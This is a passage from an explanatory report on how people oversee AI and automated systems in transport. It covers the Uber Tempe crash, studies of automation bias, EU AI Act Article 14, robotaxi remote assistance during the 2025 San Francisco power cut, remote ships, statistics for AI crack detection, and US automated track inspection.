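The operator had the authority and training to intervene, and the controls were in front of her. The safeguard existed in name only because it depended on constant attention that Uber neither supported nor checked. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not make up for that, because practised drivers in simulators take on average more than ten times as long to respond.

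When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo systems on, stopped holding back emergency braking and limited the speed to 25 mph. These changes made safety depend less on any one person's attention.

### Attention monitoring, training, explanations and alerts

Cameras that follow a driver's eyes would probably have detected the long glances in Tempe. But a driver who is watching the road may still not respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a bag in its path, and 21 of the drivers hit it while looking straight at it. They had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

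Drivers also adapt to attention warnings. In a study published in 2024, IIHS, the insurers' research institute, recorded 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 warnings. The drivers learned to satisfy the warnings quickly and did more unrelated activities around the time they appeared. Autopilot judged attention mainly by force on the steering wheel, so the finding may not apply to systems that use eye-tracking cameras.

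Training works better when it includes failures of the automation. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, reports an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could be wrong, though they still did not check everything they should have. For the train, this suggests staging missed obstacles in a simulator as well as describing them in a classroom.

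Explanations have a weaker record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make people and the AI together more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did. Those tasks are far from transport, but Gaube and colleagues conclude from a wider literature that explanations do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably.

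Alerts help if the system can detect the problem, but if it misses someone and doesn't register the failure, it gives no alert. The take-over studies show that people respond faster to sound and vibration than to a dashboard light. Frequent false alerts lead people to ignore real ones.

Some systems change which tasks people do by hand. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated engine-monitoring task to volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of an experiment. One group always got the task back, and another got it back only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both groups later noticed more automation failures than people who never got it back. A railway could similarly have attendants drive by hand for part of some shifts, which would also preserve their skills. The experiment lasted only 90 minutes,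 so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of routine work.

### What European rules ask of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider may build them into the system or specify measures for the user organisation to carry out. Other provisions determine which transport systems these requirements cover and from when.

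The overseers must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

These requirements match the research quite well, and they name a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law. But Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or response time. A provider could supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias and still leave the supervisor with no realistic chance of stopping an accident. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Evidence from realistic trials would show whether oversight is "effective" better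 than a list of features does.

In aviation, the person's role depends on the level of automation. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is human-AI teaming and level 3 is advanced automation. EASA (2024) divides teaming into cooperation, where the AI does an agreed part of the work towards the person's goal, and collaboration, where the person and the AI share an understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks as they work.

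Each step from assistant to teammate to advanced automation changes what the developer has to demonstrate about people. For an assistant, the developer must show that it does not mislead the person who decides. For a teammate, the developer must also show that the person can tell what the system is about to do clearly enough to notice a bad action and reverse it. With advanced automation, the developer can no longer count on anyone in the cockpit to catch and reverse bad actions. EASA still describes its approach as "human-centric" in its level 3 draft, so people keep some responsibilities even when there is no pilot.

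### An arrangement for air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues describe what fully specified oversight might look like for air traffic controllers who use AI. The AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts each aircraft's path, warns of possible collisions and recommends new routes. Oversight has three layers, each with its own people and timescale.

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
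|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and shift supervisors | Alerts and predictions, compared with radar and other information | Accept, change or reject advice; switch off a function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, engineers and developers | Error patterns, incidents, accepted and rejected advice | Redesign or retrain the AI |
| Compliance | Auditors and safety staff | Audit records and incident reports | Demand evidence or changes; suspend a system |

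Suppose the AI recommends turning one aircraft to avoid another, but the new path leads towards a third. The controller compares the recommendation with the radar picture, asks the pilot or a colleague about anything unclear, and chooses a different turn. The system logs the rejection. If controllers in other sectors reject similar advice, engineers can trace the wind estimates and route calculations behind it and correct the fault. Changes often run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

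Air traffic controllers have several safeguards that the operator in Tempe lacked. Radar and pilots give them information that does not depend on the AI's recommendation. They are always actively managing traffic, so overseeing the AI is part of the work they are already doing. A supervisor monitors their workload and can divide a busy sector between two people or merge quiet ones.

Gaube and colleagues note that the arrangement could fail if the workload is heavy or if it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. They also point out that the AI can save controllers the effort of working out flight paths in their heads. But controllers need that skill to recognise a bad prediction, so Bainbridge's argument applies here too. Regular practice without the AI would be a sensible addition.

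The example shows how to assign the work but includes no trial of how many bad recommendations the controllers would catch. An air navigation service could measure that by inserting known errors into simulator sessions at different times of a shift and at different traffic levels. The service would also have to plan for losing the system altogether. Many services keep a basic backup with just enough functions for every aircraft in the air to land safely.

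## Remote operators of vehicles and ships

A robotaxi has no supervisor on board, so the company running it has remote staff who can help when it gets stuck. How much they can help depends on what they can make the vehicle do and how many vehicles need them at once.

### Assisting, driving and overseeing a fleet

In remote assistance, a person answers a query from the vehicle or suggests a path, and the automated driving system (ADS) keeps control. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes. A fleet supervisor tracks the vehicles and can recall them or suspend the service, but takes no part in the driving. A British paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, uses the same three groups and adds remote termination, an order that disables automated driving until someone lifts it.

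In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The replies, from the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026) and six others, show that nearly all let remote staff assist vehicles but not drive them. Tesla also permits remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then goes no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training.

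### One request from start to finish

Motional, another robotaxi company, describes a typical request. A car meets unusual traffic controls at its pickup point. It stops, describes the situation to the assistance centre and proposes a plan. The assistant sees the surroundings through the car's outside cameras and sensors, and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The ADS then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the path clear. The company logs the exchange and may use it as training data.

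After handling a request, a remote assistant at Waymo returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

The car's final check of a remote assistant's answer works best against things the sensors can detect, such as a cyclist entering the path. It is probably weaker when the car requested help because its software could not interpret the scene, since the car then has little to test the answer against. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. In a fault tree, the assistant and the car's check should therefore not count as two independent safeguards.

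### Delay

A remote driver in the Philippines would face a delay of roughly half a second on Waymo's network, with 250 milliseconds for the picture to arrive and 250 for the command to return. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 7 metres in that time, and a further second for the driver to react would add 14 metres. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the vehicle would travel only about 2.2 metres during the half-second delay, which is a good reason for the limit.

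The companies gave Markey's office these figures for one-way delay:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the assistant, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
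| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a latency limit for remote assistance. It treats the wide range of latency figures as a serious risk.

That concern is stronger for remote driving than for remote assistance. Waymo says an assistant's answer takes seconds on average, and most of that time must be spent by the person looking and responding. A pedestrian can walk 7 metres in five seconds, so a path that was clear when the assistant looked may be blocked when the answer arrives. Cutting the network delay by a tenth of a second would hardly change that, so the car has to check the path itself.

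### When the link fails

A car that relies on remote assistance can still drive if it loses its connection. Waymo's cars are designed to find a place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks to leave the freeway. If a remotely driven car loses its connection, it has no driver, so its own software has to take over or brake at once. Tesla's system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands.

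Pulling over works only if the car can do it without help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition (the state a car is in after a safe stop) needs a minimum standard. Otherwise a company could claim that a car stopped in the middle of an intersection, waiting for an answer, is in a safe state.

Waymo can transfer work between four centres if one fails. That does not help if an earthquake cuts the mobile network around the cars. The same earthquake may also knock out traffic signals and block the places where the cars would pull over.

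### How many operators a fleet needs

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The average number of busy operators is:

1,000 × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 17

Seventeen operators would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and a small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to answer them varies widely, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three minutes with 17 operators and about six seconds with 20.

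If something raises the rate tenfold, handling every request would keep about 167 operators busy on average. With only 20 operators, 167 requests would arrive each minute at first, and only 20 would be answered. The queue would grow until most of the fleet had stopped, then level off because waiting vehicles send no new requests. If each moving vehicle needs help every six minutes, 20 operators can keep about 120 vehicles moving. The other 880 would be stopped, and each would wait about 43 minutes for an operator.

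This assumes that no vehicle can continue without an answer. If the vehicles could resolve nine in ten of their questions themselves during the surge, the load would return to 17 operators. Reducing the need for help is therefore more practical than keeping 150 extra people on call. Another option is to run fewer vehicles. Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are overloaded.

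Outsiders cannot put real numbers into this calculation, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often people help their vehicles. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Waymo (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide, or one for every 43 vehicles. If each request took a minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour. But Waymo does not publish how many vehicles are on the road at busy times, how many assistants may handle each kind of request, or how long requests take.

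### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

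The timeline below combines a Waymo filing (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Some signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
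| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire; a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars |

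Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some news and official accounts wrongly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the cars drove away from over 96% of the stops by themselves, and that some stops were unrelated to dark signals. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The emergency telephone line also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved by hand, while the city counts at least four. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, up from six on the previous Saturday, but says its staff were too busy to record them all.

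These accounts broadly agree that the cars stopped as designed and that the people meant to help them could not keep up. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The software still contributed by generating the requests for help. The queue of requests also doesn't explain why one car was blocking traffic near the substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge.

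During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to Waymo totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. That year the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. Waymo says the audit examined training and daily operations, so it did not test whether the centres could cope with a citywide emergency.

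Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic signals without power. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request confirmation less often. These changes should prevent another such surge, but an earthquake would raise other questions, for example about rubble or closed bridges. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans and joint exercises.

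### Disputes over location, licences, hours and disclosure

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and no other company in Senator Markey's inquiry uses staff abroad. The assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argues that using staff abroad adds delay and security risks, and that people who advise cars on US roads should have passed a US driving test. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local road rules and that a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events.

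The remote assistants' location probably mattered little in the power cut. Waymo told a city hearing that it "had no implications", according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and the extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. The licensing objection is stronger, because assistants may have to interpret local rules such as those for school buses. But a licence is only a rough measure of how well someone knows those rules, and Markey's office did not establish where the assistant in the school-bus case worked.

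Remote assistants work 12-hour shifts at Aurora, typically nine-hour shifts at Waymo, and shifts of seven hours and 45 minutes at May Mobility, where they get a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. The companies set these hours themselves because no federal standard governs remote assistance.

California has gone further than the federal government. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency services, and KQED reports that callers must reach a person within 30 seconds. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department approved new rules on 28 April. An analysis by the California Legislature says the rules set licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. They also let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area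 within two minutes. A car waiting in a queue for advice could easily miss that deadline.

A California bill, SB 1246, originally proposed requiring one remote operator for every three vehicles, with all operators based in the United States and licensed in California, according to a news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). Waymo would need 1,000 operators for its 3,000 vehicles. In the earlier example, 333 operators for 1,000 vehicles could handle a surge twice as large as the tenfold one, but on an ordinary day they would be busy only 5% of the time, and people with so little to do tend to lose attention. A required maximum response time, tested under a simulated surge, would address the problem more directly than a fixed ratio.

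Federal and international rules are at an early stage. Markey has announced a bill covering assistants' location, qualifications and delay. The US road-safety regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on remote assistance. At the United Nations, Britain has proposed agreeing on definitions first, then possibly adding requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected help does not arrive.

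Disclosure remains the hardest dispute to settle. Waymo initially claimed that its San Francisco stoppage figures were confidential, then published the totals in January 2026 but maintained the claim for future data. At a hearing in March, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for its fleet, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. Waymo argues that such data would reveal its technical progress to competitors. This is plausible for request rates per mile, but much less so for the time and place of stops on public streets, which passers-by can see and emergency planners need.

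### Ships with a master on shore

Delay matters less at sea than on the road. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 3 metres in half a second, which is negligible in open water. A lost connection is more serious, because the same ship travels 3.7 kilometres in ten minutes. Stopping the engine may not make the ship safe, since wind and current can carry it aground. It may have to anchor or use its thrusters to hold position. If a machine breaks down, there may be nobody on board to repair it.

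The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. As of 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. The draft sets goals for the ship and for the remote operations centre that controls it. Under the draft, designers have to define the conditions in which the ship can operate, and a fallback state for it to enter if it goes outside those conditions or loses its link to the centre.

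Under principles that IMO committees agreed in 2023, every ship must have a human master, however automated it is. The master may be on shore but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any time. At robotaxi companies, by contrast, a remote assistant answers one question and moves on, and no individual is responsible for a car throughout its trip. The maritime rule makes responsibility clearer, but a master on shore still needs a working link and enough time to act. If one person looks after several ships, a storm could also create a queue of requests for help, as a power cut can with robotaxis.

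The *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship about 80 metres long, began carrying fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn, Norway, to the nearby port of Brevik in 2022, with a crew on board. The plan was to transfer the crew's work in stages to the ship's automation and a control centre in Horten. Voyages with a crew can show whether the sensors and the link to the control centre work, but they provide little evidence of how the ship would cope with a fire or an engine failure when nobody is on board.

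## AI that inspects tracks, bridges and other structures

AI that inspects rails or bridges does not control vehicles, so its mistakes rarely cause an immediate accident. If it misses a crack in a rail, trains keep running over the crack until a later inspection finds it or the rail breaks. Engineers therefore have to assess both the detector's accuracy and the whole routine of inspections and repairs.

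### From sensor to repair

The choice of sensor depends on the type of damage. Cameras record surface cracks and missing bolts. Ultrasonic probes send sound pulses into a rail and pick up echoes from cracks inside it. Accelerometers on a bridge record how it vibrates.

A trained model marks possible defects in these data, and software ranks the defects by urgency, placing a crack on a fast main line above a similar one in a siding. A person then reviews the list, and a crew usually checks the defect on site. The maintenance manager decides whether to repair it, slow the trains or inspect it again in a few weeks.

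The model can miss a dangerous crack, the reviewer can reject it, or crews can repair it too late. Suppose the model finds 95% of dangerous cracks, the reviewer accepts 90% of those, and crews repair 95% of the accepted ones in time. The railway then repairs 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of its dangerous cracks in time.

### Crack growth and the time between inspections

A detector can find a crack only after it grows to a certain size, and the railway has to repair the crack before it grows large enough to break the rail. The time between those two points limits how many inspection passes could find the crack. The table compares two hypothetical detectors. One finds 90% of detectable cracks on each pass but runs only every 12 weeks, while the other finds 70% and runs every three weeks.

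| Time available to find the crack | Missed by the 90% detector, every 12 weeks | Missed by the 70% detector, every 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 10% | 0.8% |
| 9 weeks | 33% | 2.7% |
| 6 weeks | 55% | 9% |
| 3 weeks | 78% | 30% |

The less accurate detector does much better because it gets more chances to find each crack. The time available to find a crack shrinks if heavier trains make it grow faster, or if the railway takes longer to review and repair it. If review and repair take three weeks of a 12-week period, nine weeks remain for detection.

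These figures assume that each pass is an independent chance to find a defect, which is optimistic. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, had five people look twice, about a week apart, for 105 simulated weld cracks in X-ray images. Differences between the cracks affected the results far more than differences between the people. Tight cracks and cracks in thick metal were hard to see both times.

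If one inspection finds 90% of cracks of a given depth, two independent inspections would both miss 1% of them. The estimates from Xia and colleagues imply that both would miss about 9% if the same person inspects twice, and about 7% if two different people do. Real cracks grow between inspections, so a later inspection is more likely to find them than these figures suggest, but a different kind of sensor may help more than another inspection with the same one.

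### Probability-of-detection curves

A probability-of-detection curve shows how likely an inspection method is to find a flaw of a given size. Engineers test the method on flaws of known size, record each as found or missed, and fit a curve to the results. They often summarise the curve by *a*₉₀, the size at which the method finds 90% of flaws.

Because *a*₉₀ is an estimate, a cautious engineer uses *a*₉₀/₉₅, its upper 95% confidence limit, which may be much larger than *a*₉₀ if the test included few flaws. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as the standard way to measure inspection performance and uses it to compare human and machine inspectors.

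Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted a curve to a neural network's results on 239 photographs of bridge cracks. For a crack *a* millimetres long:

probability of detection = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(1.890 − 0.858 ln *a*)]

They compared it with two published curves for human inspectors, one from a trial by Campbell and colleagues and one, based partly on expert opinion, from the classification society DNV GL. The percentages below come from the three formulas.

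| Crack length | Neural network | Human inspectors (Campbell) | Human inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |
| *a*₉₀ | 117 mm | 139 mm | 372 mm |

The network does better than human inspectors on short cracks. On long cracks, which are usually more dangerous, the comparison depends on which curve for human inspectors is right. Campbell's trial included no cracks longer than 150 millimetres, so its figure for 300 millimetres is an extrapolation.

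The comparison probably favours the network. The photographs came from routine inspections, and inspectors had already found the cracks and marked their lengths on the steel. Cracks that people overlooked are therefore missing from the test, and the network may have learned to associate inspectors' marks with cracks. A fairer test would send people and cameras to the same unmarked bridge.

### The 29-of-29 rule

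To show that a detector finds at least 90% of cracks of one size, engineers can test it on 29 of them. If it finds them all, they can make the claim with 95% confidence, because a detector that found only 90% would pass with a probability of just:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

With 28 cracks, the probability would be 0.052, slightly too high. This is the zero-failure rule applied to cracks. Engineers who decide in advance to allow one miss need 46 cracks, and those who allow two need 61.

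As with the train's obstacle detector, a good system can easily fail such a test. One that finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. These must be 29 different cracks, not repeated photographs of the same one.

The test doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that reports a crack everywhere would pass. A fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) set every method in its comparison to a 3% false-alarm rate before plotting the detection curves.

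### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

If one track section in 1,000 is defective, a program that never reports a defect is 99.9% accurate. Kompanets and colleagues cite a less extreme case in which a crack detector scored about 90% accuracy on images of concrete bridges but classified most surface irregularities as cracks.

An average score also doesn't show how performance varies with crack size. The network in the steel-bridge study beats human inspectors on short cracks, which may make up most of a benchmark. But for a bridge whose cracks average 372 millimetres and vary little in length, Kompanets and colleagues calculate that the network would miss 3.9% of the total crack length, compared with 0.3% for human inspectors on Campbell's curve.

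Image resolution matters just as much. According to their formula, the network's chance of finding a 50-millimetre crack changes as follows:

| Pixels per millimetre | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 61% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 17 | 95% |

Kompanets and colleagues conclude that the network needs more than three pixels per millimetre to outperform conventional inspection. One of the drone cameras they consider must be less than about 3 metres from the steel to achieve this resolution. If wind or a railing keeps the drone farther back, the benchmark score no longer applies to the inspection.

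### False alarms and the people who review them

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 track sections, of which one in 1,000 is defective. It finds 99% of defects and gives a false alarm on 1% of sound sections.

- Of the 100 defective sections, it flags 99.
- Of the 99,900 sound sections, it also flags 999.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. Finding every defect would barely change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

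The reviewer sees roughly ten false alarms for each real one and may start dismissing alarms too quickly. If the reviewer dismisses one in ten of the real alarms, the share of defects that the railway acts on falls from 99% to 89%. Inspectors may also trust the system too much when it raises no alarm, and check those sections less carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

Kompanets and colleagues set their network to be very sensitive. It missed 10% of cracks and gave false alarms in 20% of images. They argue that people can easily remove the false alarms, which is reasonable for a few hundred photographs. But if a drone took 10,000 photographs and ten showed a crack, a network with the same error rates would flag about 2,000 images, and only nine of those would show a crack.

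Assistance can still be worth the extra work. In one cited case study, an inspector found 90% of cracks in concrete with a computer's help and 60% without it. The study was small and exploratory, so it does not show how well a reviewer would do after months of mostly false alarms.

### Automated track inspection in the United States

US railways are running the largest field test of whether machines can replace some human inspections. Their systems measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their relative height, under the weight of a moving train. The software does not need a trained model because it compares the measurements with written limits. But the dispute over how much visual inspection these systems can replace is relevant to AI, because the same question would apply to a trained crack detector.

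Federal rules dating from 1971 generally require people to inspect busy lines twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, asked to reduce this to twice a month and add monthly geometry measurements. The rail safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), granted only part of the request in December. Its five-year waiver lets railways inspect visually once a week if they meet several conditions:

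- They must measure the geometry of main tracks and sidings at least once a month.
- A qualified person must review the data, and every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it erroneous.
- Staff must protect traffic from a defect within 24 hours of notification, or at once if it is severe enough to lower the track's permitted speed by two or more classes.
- Each group of lines must have no more than 2 defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 of the severe kind. Otherwise, twice-weekly visual inspections resume.

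The 24 hours begin only when the qualified person validates the reading. The regulator requires prompt review but sets no deadline for it, so a backlog of false alarms could leave a real defect unprotected for longer.

The railways' main evidence comes from MxV Rail, an AAR subsidiary. According to Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, defects on the pilot lines fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles inspected, a 92% drop. Derailments caused by track defects fell from 11 to three a year, and none of the three resulted from a defect the automated systems target.

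The fall in defects is large, but some of it may come from measuring more often. If one new defect appears per 100 miles each month, a quarterly run finds three and a monthly run finds one, even though the track is deteriorating at the same rate. Finding defects sooner is useful, but it doesn't show that fewer visual inspections are safe. The derailment counts are small, and the Federal Railroad Administration notes that several railways never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during its test programmes.

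The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the track workers' union, objects that automated systems can detect only 26% of track defects and that the rest need a human inspector, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The union wants more automated inspection with no reduction in visual checks. Its figure and the railways' 92% can both be true, because a system can be excellent at finding geometry defects and unable to detect a missing bolt. But the 26% figure doesn't show how dangerous each kind of defect is.

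The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has accepted the union's basic point. Railway Age's *FRA to Congress* quotes the agency's 2023 finding that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the rules. In a later notice, the FRA (2024) wrote that geometry measurement "is not a substitute for visual track inspections".

For defects that only people can find, fewer visits mean a longer wait. These averages assume evenly spaced visits and independent chances of detection:

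| Visual inspections | Average wait if each visit finds the defect | Average wait if each visit has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.8 days | 5.3 days |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month | 7.6 days | 23 days |

The risk from the extra days depends on how fast each kind of defect becomes dangerous. The weekly limit is a sensible compromise while the regulator collects data. The regulator plans to consider further reductions after the first year.

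Frequent visual inspection does not guarantee safety either. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. Investigators partly blamed worn rail and other defects that an inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*.

Recent derailments around Altoona, Pennsylvania, are poor evidence for either side. Norfolk Southern's track there came under the waiver on 2 August 2026, and trains derailed on 11 August and 23 October. But the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026) reports another derailment on 1 December, the county's fifth of the year.

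### Inspecting trains at Deutsche Bahn

IAM4Rail, a European research project on railway maintenance, includes work on inspecting the trains themselves. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes ARGO, a Deutsche Bahn project to automate part of the visual inspection of high-speed trains. A small robot with five cameras, one on a movable arm, drives underneath the train and photographs it.

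Most photographs show no damage, so Deutsche Bahn cannot easily collect enough examples to train a model on each kind of defect. It is considering anomaly detection instead, in which a network learns what normal parts look like and scores each new image by how much it differs from them. In one example, a torn electrical connection scored high. A new design of cable might also score high, because the method detects anything unusual, whether or not it is dangerous.

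Walter and Hegemann found no code of practice that covered the whole task and no comparable system that had replaced human inspectors. Scanners in Finland and Switzerland only assist inspectors. Regulation 402/2013 therefore requires Deutsche Bahn to estimate the risk explicitly, and the company plans a shadow experiment in which the robot and a worker inspect the same trains.

Even with complete results, the comparison would be hard to judge. Suppose the trains have 100 defects, of which the worker misses ten and the robot misses eight, including six that the worker found. Using the robot alone would catch eight defects that the worker misses, but miss six that the worker finds. If those six are in brake parts and the eight are dented panels, the trains become less safe. Walter and Hegemann raise the possibility of allowing such exchanges only between functions with the same safety integrity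 level, but leave the question to future research.

Real breakages are also so rare that collecting 29 examples of each kind could take years. The project plans to add synthetic images, using different techniques to generate those for training and those for testing. Qualified maintenance staff will label the images and can choose "uncertain" as a label. The white paper describes how Deutsche Bahn intends to assess the system but gives no detection rates to show how well it works.

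### Vibration, temperature and unfamiliar bridges

Structural health monitoring uses permanent sensors to look for damage between inspections. Many systems track a bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate. For a simple structure with stiffness *k* and mass *m*, the frequency is:

*f* = (1/2π) √(*k*/*m*)

Damage that reduces a bridge's stiffness by 2% lowers its natural frequencies by about 1%, but weather can change them by much more. Bart Peeters and Guido De Roeck of the University of Leuven studied the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which engineers monitored for nearly a year and then deliberately damaged before demolishing it in 1998. In freezing weather the asphalt stiffened, and the bridge's natural frequencies rose by more than 10%. A monitoring system calibrated only in summer could have raised a false alarm at the first frost, or missed damage because the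 frost offset the drop in frequency.

Peeters and De Roeck dealt with this by modelling how each frequency varied with temperature while the bridge was healthy, then looking for departures from that pattern. Their method detected the deliberate damage, but it needed data from both cold and warm weather. It also used the bridge's condition during that period as the baseline, so a crack already there when monitoring began would have counted as normal.

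The model also applied to only one bridge. Another bridge has different frequencies and responds differently to cold, so engineers would have to collect new baseline data. Crack detectors that use photographs may be easier to transfer, but Kompanets and colleagues divided their data by image rather than by bridge, so the network may have trained on other photographs of the bridges in its test. To find out how it would perform on an unfamiliar bridge, engineers would have to test it on bridges that appear in none of the training photographs.

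## AI that helps run power grids, rail traffic and freight

The effects of a wrong switching command on a power grid can spread across the network within minutes, so there may be no time for a second check, as there usually is when an inspection misses a crack. Electricity divides among all connected lines according to their physical properties, so when one line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the others. If that overloads a second line, automatic protection disconnects it too, and the remaining lines have to carry even more.

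Operators cannot make a power grid safe by shutting it down, because that would cause the blackout they want to prevent. Generation has to match demand at every moment, so AI in a control room needs a fallback that keeps the power on.

### How operators check a proposed action

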